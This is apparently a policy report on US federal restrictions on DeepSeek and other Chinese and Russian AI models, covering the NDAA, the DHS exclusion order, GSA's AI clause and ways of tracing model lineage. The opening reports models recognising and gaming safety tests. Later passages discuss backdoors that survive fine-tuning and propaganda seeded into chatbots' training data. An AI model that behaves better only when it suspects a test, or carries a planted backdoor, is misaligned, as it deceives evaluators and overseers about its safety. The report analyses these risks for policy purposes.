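Models can recognise when they are being tested, which is a growing problem for every evaluator. Chow (2026) reported in *Like US models, Chinese AI is learning to 'game' safety tests* that within a few months Chinese models had gone from almost never noticing tests to noticing them nearly as often as American models. DeepSeek V4 Pro's reasoning in one test included a remark that the scenario was probably fictional. If a model behaves better when it suspects a test, its scores will overstate its safety. This may partly explain recent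 improvements in Chinese models' scores, and it affects American models' scores as well.

### Qwen, Russia and the future of public results

CAISI seems to have published no separate evaluation of a Qwen model, although Qwen is the largest model family on Hugging Face. Qwen3-Next appears only as a comparison in the censorship results for Kimi K2 Thinking. An agency deciding whether a contractor may use Qwen would find almost nothing official on how easily it is hijacked. CAISI's results for GLM-5.2 show that relying on DeepSeek's scores instead would be risky.

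It may also become harder to learn what CAISI finds. In June 2026 President Trump ordered the Treasury, the National Security Agency and CISA to set up a classified process for measuring AI models' hacking ability. Senator Ted Budd (2026) then wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings, and asked them to let it keep publishing where possible. CAISI published three more assessments of Chinese models in the next three months, so any such order did not stop publication completely. But it appears not to have published a measurement of political slant since December 2025, and most of the models it tested then have newer versions. The exceptions in the bans on Chinese models determine whether CAISI can keep testing those models.

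The US government does not appear to have published an evaluation of a Russian model. CAISI's mandate covers "adversaries'" systems in general, so it could test GigaChat. It could reuse its hijacking and jailbreak tests almost unchanged, but it would need new questions to measure political slant, since a model that is candid about Tiananmen Square may still repeat the Kremlin's account of the war in Ukraine.

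## The bans now in force

The only mandatory federal bans are on DeepSeek, and they come from two measures. The National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2026, the annual defence policy law, covers the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies. Its deadlines run from 18 December 2025, when the president signed it, according to Crowell & Moring's *The FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025). The DHS order covers civilian agencies and is based on a 2018 purchasing law. Neither measure contains a mandatory ban on Chinese and Russian models in general, although some published summaries of the NDAA describe one. A poor result in a CAISI test doesn't oblige any agency to stop using a model.

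### Section 1532 and the Defense Department

Section 1532 of the NDAA gave the Secretary of Defense 30 days, until 17 January 2026, to require the department to remove "covered artificial intelligence" from its systems and devices and keep it off them. The term covers any AI developed by DeepSeek, including successors to current models. It also covers AI from High Flyer, the Chinese hedge fund behind DeepSeek, and from any company that High Flyer owns, funds or supports, or in which it holds at least 20 percent. The section sets no minimum for funding, so a smaller investment could be enough. The full text is in *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1532*, an entry in AGORA, an archive of AI laws based at Georgetown University.

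The definition depends on who developed the model, so it covers DeepSeek whether an office uses the app, calls the API or runs the weights on a Pentagon server.

Since the same January date, the ban has also applied directly to contractors, which may not use covered AI in performing a Defense Department contract. For example, an aircraft maker can't use DeepSeek to draft maintenance manuals for the Air Force, even on its own computers. It can still use DeepSeek to answer questions from airlines, because the ban covers only work on the defence contract. The text doesn't mention subcontractors, so the Pentagon may need contract clauses to bind them.

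Lawyers and analysts describe the scope of this ban differently. According to WilmerHale's *What the NDAA Means for AI and Cybersecurity* (2025), the Pentagon may not use or acquire AI systems domiciled in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* gives a similarly broad account, which carries some weight because the service works for Congress. But GovWin's *Which AI Provisions Made it into the Final FY 2026 NDAA?* names only DeepSeek and High Flyer.

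The statute supports the narrow reading. The confusion probably comes from two similar defined terms. "Covered artificial intelligence" means AI from DeepSeek and High Flyer's group, and the Secretary must remove it. A "covered artificial intelligence company" is any AI company based in one of the four countries, or under the unmitigated ownership, control or influence of one. It also includes those on the Commerce Department's combined list of export-control and sanctions targets or on the Pentagon's list of Chinese military companies. Alibaba, Moonshot, Sber and Yandex would almost certainly qualify.

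For these companies, however, the Secretary only had to "consider issuing" guidance to remove their AI, and only if the Secretary determined that it posed a national security risk. The Secretary could therefore have complied by considering guidance and deciding not to issue it.

If an Air Force office has downloaded both DeepSeek's V4 Pro and one of Alibaba's Qwen models, it has to delete V4 Pro. Section 1532 doesn't stop it from keeping the Qwen model unless the Secretary issues guidance against Alibaba's models. Such guidance would automatically bind contractors too. The Secretary could therefore bring most Chinese and Russian models under the ban, company by company, without going back to Congress.

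It is unclear how fully the Pentagon has carried out section 1532. The section doesn't require the Secretary to publish the removal order or report to Congress, so the public might not learn of a missed deadline. For the Navy, the law mostly confirmed an existing rule, since it had told its members not to use DeepSeek almost a year earlier. It is also unclear whether the Secretary has issued guidance against any other company. In November 2026 the two House committees were still recommending a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work. This suggests that the Pentagon had no such general ban, but only weakly, because the recommendation also covered civilian contracts.

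A separate rule, in the defence act for fiscal year 2024, has barred the Pentagon since 30 June 2026 from signing contracts with companies on its list of Chinese military companies. This rule stops the department from buying a subscription from a listed company, but not from downloading free weights, which requires no contract.

### Section 6604 and the intelligence agencies

Congress dealt with the intelligence agencies less directly, in Section 6604 of the same law, which required the Director of National Intelligence to write standards and guidelines for removing DeepSeek from their national security systems. The first version was due within 60 days, by 16 February 2026. The text that AGORA reproduces covers "the DeepSeek application or any successor application or service", with exceptions for national security purposes and research.

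This wording is narrower than section 1532 because an application is different from a model. An analyst who opened DeepSeek's app would clearly be using the covered application, but an agency that ran DeepSeek's weights inside its own software might not be, unless the Director's standards go further than the statute or "service" is read very broadly.

The narrower wording matters mainly for the CIA and for intelligence offices in civilian departments such as State and the Treasury. Nine of the 18 members of the intelligence community, including the National Security Agency, belong to the Defense Department, so section 1532 already bars them from using DeepSeek's weights. Outsiders can't easily tell how the Director has resolved the difference, because section 6604 concerns systems whose security rules are often secret.

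### How officials exclude a supplier

Congress has passed no equivalent AI ban for civilian agencies. DHS instead issued its DeepSeek order under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), which is not specific to AI and lets officials exclude risky information technology suppliers from federal purchasing. The Director of National Intelligence issued the first order under the act in September 2025, against Acronis AG, a Swiss maker of backup and security software. That order applied only to intelligence agencies. The DeepSeek order appears to be the first to cover civilian agencies.

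The process starts with the Federal Acquisition Security Council (FASC). An official from the White House budget office chairs it, and its members come from the departments of Homeland Security, Defense, Justice and Commerce, the General Services Administration (GSA) and the intelligence agencies. The council gathers information about a supplier and decides whether to recommend an order. Its recommendation must summarise the risk and explain why less intrusive measures would not be enough.

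An obvious less intrusive measure for DeepSeek would have been to bar the app and the API but let agencies run the weights themselves. DHS seems to have published its order without the council's recommendation, so outsiders can't tell whether the council considered this option or, if it did, why it rejected it.

The council then notifies the supplier, which has 30 days to argue against the recommendation. The notice must give the council's reasons, but the council can withhold anything that would harm national security or law enforcement if disclosed. If DeepSeek had its full 30 days before an order dated 24 July, it must have received the notice by 24 June.

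The Secretary of Homeland Security, the Secretary of Defense or the Director of National Intelligence then decides, depending on the agencies concerned. The Secretary of Defense's authority also covers most national security systems anywhere in the government, and the Director's covers systems that hold sensitive compartmented information, the most tightly controlled kind of intelligence. An order can exclude a supplier from future purchases, require agencies to remove existing products, or both. If all three officials issue matching orders, the supplier is barred from the whole federal market, and GSA helps remove its products from government-wide contracts.

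The official must review each order at least once a year and can rescind it. The supplier can also petition the US Court of Appeals for the D.C. Circuit within 60 days of learning about the order. The judges decide whether the order was arbitrary, unlawful or without substantial support in the record. The government can show them classified evidence that the supplier never sees.

DeepSeek would probably find it hard to win such a case. According to Law360's *DC Circ. Anthropic Ruling Could Chill Contractor Speech*, the D.C. Circuit relied on a broad reading of the act when it backed the Defense Department's removal of Anthropic from its supply chain. The ruling doesn't settle how the court would treat an order like the one against DeepSeek, because the department used a related power that lets an agency exclude a supplier from its own purchases without a recommendation from the council. But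 an American company with a public record of government work lost, so a Chinese company that stores its users' data in China is unlikely to do better.

### What contractors have to do

An order binds agencies, and a standard contract clause from the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the rulebook for federal purchasing, extends it to their contractors. The clause, FAR 52.204-30, bars a contractor from supplying an excluded product or using one in performing the contract, and the contractor must include the same prohibition in its subcontracts.

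Suppose a company runs a help desk for the Department of Agriculture, and its software contains a DeepSeek model. The company has to check SAM.gov, the government's website for contractors, at least every three months for new orders. If it finds one against DeepSeek, it must investigate whether it has supplied or used anything the order covers. Once it identifies the DeepSeek model, it has three business days to tell the department which product is involved and what it has done so far. It then has ten business days to explain how it will fix the problem and prevent it from happening again.

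By submitting an offer for new work, a company similarly represents that it has made a "reasonable inquiry" and isn't proposing an excluded product, unless it discloses one and asks the agency to seek a waiver.

The weak point is the definition of a reasonable inquiry, which requires a company to look for information already in its possession but not to commission an audit. If the company bought a component containing a DeepSeek model that the supplier had renamed, its files might not mention DeepSeek, and it could truthfully report that it had found nothing. The clause should work well against products that a contractor knows contain DeepSeek, but not against the disguised copies that worry the House Homeland Security Committee.

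The government has been rewriting the FAR and moving these duties into a combined clause on security prohibitions, so they may appear under a different clause number in newer contracts.

### The order against DeepSeek

Homeland Security Secretary Markwayne Mullin issued Exclusion and Removal Order 2026-01, and DHS made it public on 20 October 2026 as an appendix to a Federal Register notice (document 2026-21447). Bot Mutiny quotes much of it.

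The order requires civilian agencies to stop buying from DeepSeek and its affiliates immediately, whether through ordinary contracts, lists of approved products, service providers' equipment lists or online marketplaces. Agencies must also immediately remove DeepSeek's products from their systems or ask for an exception. The removal requirement covers third-party products and services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", but it is unclear which models built on or trained from DeepSeek's fall under that phrase.

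EconoTimes' *DHS Order Extends DeepSeek Restrictions to Third-Party Products* (2026) presents the DHS order's main extension as its coverage of other companies' products that use DeepSeek. This is also the hardest part to carry out, because a contractor that built its product around DeepSeek may need months to replace the model, whereas an agency can delete an app in an afternoon. The order has no phase-in period, so an agency that can't remove a product at once needs an exception.

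The order encourages but does not require agencies to take precautions until removal is complete, such as monitoring traffic entering and leaving their networks, keeping more detailed logs, tightening controls against data theft and flagging unusual activity. Monitoring outgoing traffic could help even an agency that believes it has no DeepSeek products, because it could reveal a product that secretly calls DeepSeek's API. But none of these examples deals with code that DeepSeek has already written. If the programmer at the Department of Agriculture used DeepSeek for a login page last spring, deleting the model wouldn't fix a flaw in the page.

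Under FASCSA, Mullin has no power over national security systems or systems that handle compartmented intelligence, so the carve-out for national security systems doesn't mean that DHS thinks DeepSeek is safe on them.

The division of powers seems to leave a small gap. Section 1532 covers only the Defense Department's systems, and section 6604 covers only those of the intelligence agencies. A national security system that belongs to the Treasury, but not to its intelligence office, appears to fall outside both sections and the DHS order. The practical danger is low because strict rules limit what software anyone can install on such systems. The Secretary of Defense could close the gap with a matching order.

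### DHS's reasons

Most of Mullin's reasons are familiar concerns about data: DeepSeek's servers are in China, Chinese law gives the government wide access to the data companies hold, and NowSecure found faults in the iPhone app. Another reason in the order is that DeepSeek may track users by "fingerprinting" their devices, which means recognising a device from its settings and other technical details.

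The main argument for banning weights on an agency's own server is one sentence: "The models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities." This argument rests on a possibility, since nobody has publicly documented a deliberate backdoor in any DeepSeek model.

DHS could have made a stronger case by citing CAISI's hijacking results and CrowdStrike's tests of the code R1 writes, which apply wherever the models run. But those tests covered particular versions, some of them now old, and would support a rule about model quality better than a ban on everything DeepSeek makes.

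Johnson (2026) pointed out in *DHS to ban DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies* that some of the privacy concerns could apply to other Chinese models and to American ones. The concern about Chinese law applies equally to Alibaba's and Moonshot's own services in China, but DeepSeek is the only Chinese AI developer the order names.

FASCSA's procedure helps explain this. The council has to build a case against each supplier, notify it and wait for its reply, so an order against Alibaba would need its own recommendation, however similar the reasoning. This makes officials show their evidence for each company, but it is slow in a market where a new developer can become important within months.

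In September, after the order's listed date, three agencies publicly accused DeepSeek and other Chinese companies of distilling American models by extracting "billions of tokens" from them, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. The order doesn't cite this accusation. It is a serious commercial complaint, but it provides little evidence about whether a copy of DeepSeek would harm the agency running it.

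### Three dates for one order

The ban began well before the public heard about it. The order's cover lists 24 July as its original release date, according to EconoTimes, and Bot Mutiny takes the same date from the appendix to the DHS notice. DHS filed the notice 87 days later, on 19 October, according to EconoTimes' *DHS Files DeepSeek Order Notice 87 Days After Its Listed Release Date* (2026), and the Federal Register published it the next day. DHS's general counsel, James H. Percival II, signed the notice, which is separate from Mullin's order.

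Johnson, however, reports that Mullin's letter ordered the exclusion on 26 June. Mullin may have signed the letter in June and DHS may have released it to agencies in July, but neither account confirms this. The July date is better supported as the start of the ban because both other accounts give it as the date of the order itself.

It is also unclear why DHS waited until October to publish the notice in the Federal Register. The order took effect when DHS issued it, and agencies could receive it directly, so the notice announced a ban already in force. DHS may have wanted agencies to start removing DeepSeek before the ban became public, or the paperwork may have been slow.

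The delay matters more for contractors. A company that relied on the Federal Register would have learned in October that its product had been unacceptable since July. Bot Mutiny points out that the notice doesn't explain how to count the 60 days for requesting an exception. If they also ran from 24 July, they ended on 22 September, four weeks before publication.

On 20 October, Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning objected to the order, accusing Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security" and politicising trade and technology, according to a TechCrunch report quoted by Bot Mutiny. Mao promised to protect Chinese companies' rights and interests but named no retaliation. TechCrunch's report included no statement from DeepSeek. South Korea had already restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February 2025, according to The Korea Times.

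### GSA's clause on foreign control

A contract clause that GSA put into effect on 19 October 2026 is the closest thing to a general rule for civilian agencies. It applies when the government buys a large language model (LLM), the type of AI behind chatbots, or a product that has one as an important feature. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) lists chatbots, agents and document tools among the products the clause covers.

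GSA's June draft of the clause softened the rules on foreign models, replacing an earlier flat prohibition with a set of criteria (Holland & Knight, 2026). Contractors would have to "maximize the use" of LLMs that American companies develop, manage and operate (Parker Poe, 2026). The core model could not come from an organisation under the direction, influence or control of an adversary government. The draft took its list of adversaries from Commerce Department regulations, which name China and Russia, among others. It still allowed incidental foreign components, such as open-source software, if they didn't create a risk of foreign control.

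The final clause still contains requirements on a model's origin, ownership and foreign control. Contractors don't have to pass those requirements on to subcontractors for fully open models, whose developers publish the training data and code as well as the weights. This exception doesn't cover models with only their weights published, according to Will (2026), *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*. Qwen and Kimi are open-weight models, so a company selling an agency a chatbot built on Kimi would be subject to the foreign-control requirements.

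GSA's clause doesn't cover an agency that downloads free model weights without a contract, or a contractor that uses an LLM only for its own internal work. A defence contractor, by contrast, can't use DeepSeek internally for work on a Pentagon contract. GSA adopted the clause as a "class deviation", a departure from its usual rules that lasts until GSA withdraws it or writes a formal regulation. Contracting officers can add the clause to existing contracts but don't have to. GSA planned to add it to its main contract schedule on 6 November.

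Where the clause applies, it also lets the government test the LLM for bias, truthfulness and safety, and suspend its use at any time, regardless of the model's origin. An agency that came to distrust a product built on Qwen could therefore stop using it without waiting for DHS to act against Alibaba.

### Which models agencies can still use

Apart from the GSA clause, no measure described here specifically bars Qwen, Kimi or a Russian model, unless the Secretary of Defense has issued guidance under section 1532. Even without a ban, agencies normally have to complete a security review before they put any software on their systems, and a reviewer could reject a Chinese model for the same reasons DHS gave for banning DeepSeek.

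The Treasury put full blocking sanctions on the Russian bank Sber in April 2022, which makes buying GigaChat from it impractical regardless of the AI rules. But Sber and Yandex, another Russian company, have both published the weights of some of their models, and neither the DHS order nor section 6604 mentions them.

| Who | DeepSeek | Qwen, Kimi and Russian models | What could extend the ban |
|---|---|---|---|
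| Defense Department, including its intelligence agencies | Ban on all models (section 1532) | No automatic ban | Guidance from the Secretary of Defense |
| Defence contractors | Ban on use in Pentagon contract work | No automatic ban | The same guidance, which would bind contractors too |
| Other intelligence agencies, such as the CIA | Removal of the app and successor services from national security systems (section 6604) | Not covered | An order from the Director of National Intelligence |
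| Civilian agencies' ordinary systems | Ban on buying, and a duty to remove (DHS order) | Usable if the agency's own security rules allow it | A new DHS order for each supplier |
| Civilian agencies' national security systems, outside the intelligence agencies | Apparently outside all three measures | Outside all three measures | An order from the Secretary of Defense |
| Civilian contractors | Ban on supplying it or using it in contract work (FAR 52.204-30) | Usable unless the contract forbids it | A new DHS order for each supplier |
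| Companies selling AI under GSA's new clause | Ban under the DHS order | Subject to the clause's foreign-control requirements | A stricter clause or a formal regulation |

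## Deciding which models count, and whether origin tracks risk

Before a contracting officer can apply any of these bans to a new chatbot, someone has to decide which companies count as Chinese or Russian and which models count as their work. The rules identify the companies by name, by home country, by ownership or control, or by presence on a government list, but they provide much less guidance on which models to attribute to them.

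### Four tests of a company's origin

Rules that name a company are the easiest to apply. The DHS order names DeepSeek, and section 1532 names DeepSeek and its backer High Flyer, so an officer can often decide in minutes whether a model is covered. But if some of DeepSeek's researchers left and founded a new company without High Flyer's money, neither measure would automatically cover its models.

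Congress tried to limit such gaps by including "successor" AI and any AI company that High Flyer funds or supports. The law firm Freshfields' *AI Supply Chain and Security* (2026) warns that it is hard to tell how far these terms reach. High Flyer is an investment fund, and section 1532 doesn't specify whether buying a few shares in an AI company counts as supporting it. Congress had a reason to look beyond ownership. High Flyer is reportedly DeepSeek's only funder, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DeepSeek and the Race to Develop Artificial Intelligence* (2025), but a separate partnership formally holds almost all of DeepSeek's shares.

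A company's home country can be hard to establish. Section 1532's wider category, which triggers no automatic ban, includes AI companies "domiciled" in China, Russia, Iran or North Korea. Lawyers often treat a company's place of incorporation as its domicile. By that test, Alibaba's parent company would be domiciled in the Cayman Islands, although its headquarters are in Hangzhou. The U.S. Senate's *No Adversarial AI Act* (2025) avoids this problem by also counting companies that have their headquarters or principal place of business in one of the four countries.

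Companies can also move to another country. The Chinese founders of Manus, which makes an AI agent, moved the company to Singapore in 2025. Yandex's Dutch parent sold its Russian business in 2024, renamed itself Nebius and now rents computing power to American AI developers. A restriction based on headquarters would no longer cover either company once it moved, although its staff and software had hardly changed.

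The Senate bill's ownership test covers any company in which people or companies from an adversary country together hold at least 20 percent, directly or indirectly. Three Chinese investors with 8, 7 and 6 percent of an American start-up would therefore bring it under the bill. Indirect stakes are harder to count because the bill doesn't specify a method. If a Chinese fund owns half of a Singapore company that owns 30 percent of an American developer, multiplying the two stakes gives 15 percent, which is below the threshold, but counting the Singapore company's whole stake gives 30 percent.

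For companies outside High Flyer's group, Section 1532 has the Secretary of Defense decide whether a covered nation has "unmitigated" ownership, control or influence, using the rules that already apply to contractors with classified work. Under those rules, a foreign-owned company can sometimes keep its contracts by handing control to American directors with security clearances. This is a better test of who actually controls a company than a fixed ownership percentage, which the section doesn't set for these companies, but it requires an investigation, and private companies don't usually publish their shareholders.

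Finally, a company can count because it is on a government list. Anyone can check a list, but it may take officials years to add a company, and their reasons may have little to do with AI.

### Alibaba's place on the Pentagon's list

The Pentagon added Alibaba to its section 1260H list of Chinese military companies twice in 2026. In February it posted a new version that included Alibaba, then quickly withdrew it. Kharon, a company that researches sanctions risk, reported that the official who requested the withdrawal gave no explanation. Alibaba had indicated it would take legal action, according to *Chinese Company Names Suddenly 'Withdrawn' From Federal US Government List* (2026), and the search company Baidu "categorically rejects" its own inclusion.

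On 8 June the Pentagon listed both companies after all, in a batch of 17 parent companies and 48 subsidiaries. It cited Alibaba's government ties rather than the behavior of its Qwen models: an indirect affiliation with the Chinese agency that oversees state-owned companies, and contributions, through projects with the industry ministry, to military-civil fusion, China's policy of using civilian technology for military purposes.

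Lawyers' reading of what the listing means for Qwen differs from the statute's text. Kobes, Townsend and colleagues (2026), in *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List*, write that section 1532 already bars contractors from using any listed company's AI on Pentagon contracts without a waiver. If they are right, the ban began to apply to Qwen on 8 June without anyone at the Pentagon deciding on Qwen itself.

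The text that AGORA reproduces still requires the Secretary of Defense to issue guidance first, based on a finding of risk to national security. The text is unclear about whether that finding must concern the company or its AI, which could determine whether one finding would cover every Qwen model.

The Secretary could probably have issued guidance against Alibaba before June, because it is based in China. The listing removes any doubt raised by the company's incorporation in the Cayman Islands and gives the Secretary a ready-made reason to act, but it doesn't impose the ban by itself.

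In practice, the broad reading may affect contractors more than the text does. Freshfields also described the ban as covering all listed companies, and a contractor that knowingly makes a false statement to get paid can owe triple damages under the False Claims Act. A cautious contractor may drop Qwen because its lawyers can't rule out the broad reading.

Another law could soon have a similar effect on Pentagon purchases. On 30 June 2027, the restriction on contracts with listed companies expands to cover goods and services that include those companies' goods or services. Kobes and colleagues note that it is unclear how far down the supply chain the regulations will go. It is also unclear whether weights a company downloaded for free count as Alibaba's "goods or services". If they do, the Pentagon could no longer buy a chatbot built on Qwen, even if the Secretary never issues guidance under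 section 1532.

### American products built on Chinese weights

The congressional investigation of Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere is the best-known evidence that American products use Chinese models, but some American companies have been open about using them. In February 2025 the search company Perplexity released R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 further trained to remove Chinese censorship. Later that year Nvidia released its OpenReasoning-Nemotron models, which it made by training Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models further on answers generated by DeepSeek-R1.

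Some Chinese models are also built on American ones. When DeepSeek released R1, it published smaller models made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers. A ban on AI "developed by DeepSeek" covers these models, although Meta did most of the training.

None of the three federal measures states how much further training turns a Chinese model into an American one. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines offer one possible rule, though it was written for a different purpose. Under that rule, a company that modifies a general-purpose model becomes responsible for the result as a new model if the modification takes more than a third of the computing used for the original. Anysphere said that about a quarter of the computing behind Composer 2, its coding model, went into the Moonshot base. If so, Anysphere's modification took about three times as much computing as the base, and Composer 2 would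 count as Anysphere's model under the European rule.

The amount of computing spent on further training would be a sensible way to decide who has to write a model's documentation, but a poor way to judge security. Some backdoors have survived further training, and the amount of computing doesn't show whether a particular one did.

### Tracing a model's ancestry

If a vendor won't say what its product is built on, an investigator with access to the weights can often find out. The simplest method treats the same layer of two models as two long lists of numbers, $w$ and $v$, and measures how closely they line up:

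$$\text{similarity} = \frac{w \cdot v}{\lVert w \rVert \, \lVert v \rVert}.$$

Identical lists score 1. For two independently trained models whose weights are centred on zero, the score is typically about $1/\sqrt{n}$ above or below zero, where $n$ is the number of weights. A layer with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has about 16.8 million weights, so a chance score would be about 0.0002 above or below zero. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight only slightly, so a derivative tends to score close to 1 against its parent.

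A dishonest vendor can defeat this simple version by changing the order of the model's internal units, which scrambles the lists without changing the model's answers. Better methods match up the units first or compare quantities that don't depend on their order. Even these usually need the weights, which an agency rarely gets when it buys a finished product.

An investigator who can see only a model's answers has to look for unusual traits it shares with another model. In 2024 a student team, some of them at Stanford, released Llama3-V, a model that could interpret images. The Chinese developers of another model, MiniCPM, noticed that Llama3-V could read characters from a collection of ancient bamboo slips and made the same mistakes as their own model. They had trained MiniCPM on unpublished scans of the slips. The students apologised and withdrew Llama3-V. MiniCPM was itself built partly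 on Llama, a model from the American company Meta.

Asking a model to identify itself works much less well. DeepSeek's V3 sometimes said it was ChatGPT, probably because its training text contained ChatGPT's answers. The same problem makes distillation hard to trace, because a distilled model can pick up another model's habits without sharing any of its weights.

These methods are most useful for checking a vendor's statement about where its model came from. If a company tells an agency that its model is based on Llama, an auditor with the weights can test that quickly. Identifying an unknown parent among thousands of candidates is harder, and finding it wouldn't show whether the model was safe.

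### Five cases under three measures

The same model can be legal or illegal for an agency to use, depending on how the agency gets it. The table compares the two bans in force with the No Adversarial AI Act as introduced in June 2025.

| Case | DHS order (civilian agencies) | Section 1532 (Defense Department and its contractors) | No Adversarial AI Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or API | Ban | Ban | Agencies would have to consider removing it |
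| DeepSeek's weights on a US cloud | Almost certainly a ban | Ban | Unclear, because an American company provides the service |
| A US company's derivative of Qwen | No ban, unless DeepSeek's models also played a part | No ban without guidance, and unclear even with it | Probably outside the bill |
| Software written with DeepSeek's help | Unclear | Ban on using DeepSeek for the contract work, but not on the finished software | Outside the bill |
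| A router that sometimes picks a Chinese model | Ban if it uses DeepSeek | Ban if it uses DeepSeek | Depends on who runs the chosen model |

**DeepSeek's own service** is the easy case under both existing bans. The bill would be weaker than its reputation suggests, since it would only require agencies to "review and consider" excluding AI from companies on a new government list. They would have to consider using at least the power that the Pentagon used against Anthropic. The list would contain AI made by "a foreign adversary", which the bill defines as a country, and it defines the term only for the section on agencies' duties. The sponsors surely meant to include private companies like DeepSeek, but the text should say so.

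Suppose the Treasury rents access to DeepSeek's V4 Pro from an American cloud company that runs the model on its own servers. Section 1532 wouldn't apply to the Treasury, but it would bar a Pentagon office from doing the same, because DeepSeek developed the model. The DHS order covers both DeepSeek's products and third-party services "developed using DeepSeek implementations", so the Treasury would almost certainly have to stop. The bill is less clear. Its list would cover AI that an adversary "produced or developed", but agencies would only have to consider removing AI "provided by" a foreign adversary entity. The cloud company could argue that it was the provider.

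The DHS order doesn't mention Alibaba, Qwen's developer, so a civilian agency could buy a US company's derivative of Qwen unless the agency's own security rules or GSA's new contract clause prevented it. A derivative like Nvidia's would be a harder case because its training data included DeepSeek's answers. If the Secretary of Defense issued guidance against Alibaba's AI, the Pentagon would still have to decide whether Alibaba or the American company had "developed" the derivative. The word "successor" wouldn't settle this, because section 1532 uses it only for DeepSeek and High Flyer's group.

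A contractor's programmer used DeepSeek last spring to write part of a payroll system. The finished system contains no AI model and never contacts DeepSeek. Whether the Department of Agriculture has to remove it depends on what "developed using DeepSeek implementations" means.

The widest reading covers this system because the programmer used DeepSeek to develop it. The narrowest covers only products that contain or call a DeepSeek model. A middle reading also covers models fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights or trained on its answers. The Korea Times implied the narrowest reading when it described the order as covering products "using" DeepSeek implementations, and Bot Mutiny paraphrased the phrase as products "built on" them.

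DHS's reasons fit the narrower readings better. The payroll system doesn't send prompts to China. It could contain a flaw that DeepSeek wrote, but reviewing the code would address that more directly than deleting the system. The widest reading would also be nearly impossible to enforce, since an agency can't reliably tell from finished code which tool a programmer used. And if training on DeepSeek's text were enough, the order could cover any new model, including American ones, trained on web pages that contain DeepSeek's answers. Still, a contractor that wants to be safe has to plan for a wider reading until DHS rules it out.

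Section 1532 is clearer. It bars contractors from using DeepSeek while performing a Pentagon contract, but it does not cover code DeepSeek has written, so code that a contractor wrote with DeepSeek in 2025 could stay.

A routing service sends each prompt to one of several models, depending on price, difficulty or which servers are free. Suppose a defence contractor uses a router that sends 2 percent of the contractor's prompts to DeepSeek, a Chinese model, without the contractor knowing. The contractor would still be breaking the law, because Section 1532 has no exception for contractors who don't know what they are using. If the router chose Qwen, another Chinese model, neither existing ban would apply without further action.

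Trying out the service is a poor way to discover this. If each of 50 test prompts has an independent 2 percent chance of going to DeepSeek, the chance that none of them does is

$$0.98^{50} \approx 0.36.$$

Even if one did, the tester would have to recognise DeepSeek's answer. It would be much easier to demand a log of which model answered each prompt and a setting that restricts the router to named models. OpenRouter, an American company that sells access to hundreds of models, already names the model in its replies to customers' software. But a vendor that builds a product on such a service may not pass this on to the agency.

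For civilian purchases, the GSA clause requires contractors to use statements from subcontractors and records of their checks to show that they comply, according to *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause*. That gives an agency grounds to ask for a router's list of models, although a subcontractor could still get the list wrong.

### Which risks origin predicts

The nationality of the company running the servers predicts very well whether Beijing can demand an agency's prompts, whichever model the company runs. The developer's nationality predicts censorship fairly well, but code quality and resistance to hijacking poorly. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 wrote the safest code in Booz Allen's test, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 was far harder to hijack than DeepSeek's models.

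Nobody knows how well a model's origin predicts whether it has a backdoor, because there are no confirmed cases to count. Supporters of bans can still reasonably argue that origin matters because tests for backdoors are weak. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1 in 100 Chinese models and 1 in 1,000 American models has a backdoor, and that a scanner finds half of them and never raises a false alarm. A Chinese model that passes still has about a 0.5 percent chance of having a backdoor, compared with 0.05 percent for an American one. A scanner that found 99 percent of backdoors would reduce these figures to about 0.01 and 0.001 percent. The risk is still ten times higher for the Chinese model, but both risks are now small enough that many agencies might ignore the difference. The case for judging models by origin should therefore weaken as scanners improve.

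The argument assumes that Chinese developers are more likely to plant backdoors. Legal compulsion is a reason to think so, but it doesn't establish how likely backdoors are. If the true rates were 1 in 100,000 for Chinese developers and 1 in a million for others, the risk would be ten times higher with Chinese models but would hardly be worth acting on for ordinary work.

Another argument for using origin is that it costs little to check. An officer can look up DeepSeek's address without a laboratory, but most of that saving disappears with derivatives, because somebody has to trace the model inside the product. Udinmwen (2026), in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems*, called third-party implementations a major tracking challenge. EconoTimes noted that the public documents behind the DHS order include no estimate of what agencies or suppliers will have to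 spend.

Nvidia proposed a different basis for the rules in its comments on GSA's clause in the summer of 2026. Its external affairs chief, Bruce Andrews, wrote, "Obligations should follow the data, not the model's authorship," as quoted by Will. Nvidia has a commercial interest, since it sells chips that run Chinese models and has published models built on Qwen. But its principle fits the data risk well, because it would put strict duties on whoever holds the government's prompts and none on the developer of weights that stay on an American server. It would not address flaws in the weights themselves.

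### American models and Russian propaganda

A rule based on the developer's nationality would not protect an agency that buys only American models from people who tamper with a model after its developer has finished it. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* lists some of the people who could plant a backdoor at that stage: those who fine-tune the model, merge it with another, compress it to run on cheaper machines, or maintain the agent software around it.

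Foreign governments can also try to influence American models through the public web. The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites, republishes Kremlin propaganda in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a Washington group that studies disinformation, estimated that the network publishes at least 3.6 million articles a year. Few people visit the sites, so researchers suspect that the articles are partly meant for AI developers' web crawlers to collect.

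In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, asked ten leading chatbots about 15 false claims spread by the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. The chatbots repeated the claims about a third of the time. Most of the ten were American products, so a ban on Russian models would not have covered them.

A later study in the *Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review* found a smaller problem. About 5 percent of answers from the four chatbots it tested repeated Russian disinformation, and 8 percent referred to the network's sites. The references mostly appeared when the question was so narrow that few reliable pages discussed it. NewsGuard had chosen claims that the network was known to push, so its higher figure doesn't describe ordinary use.

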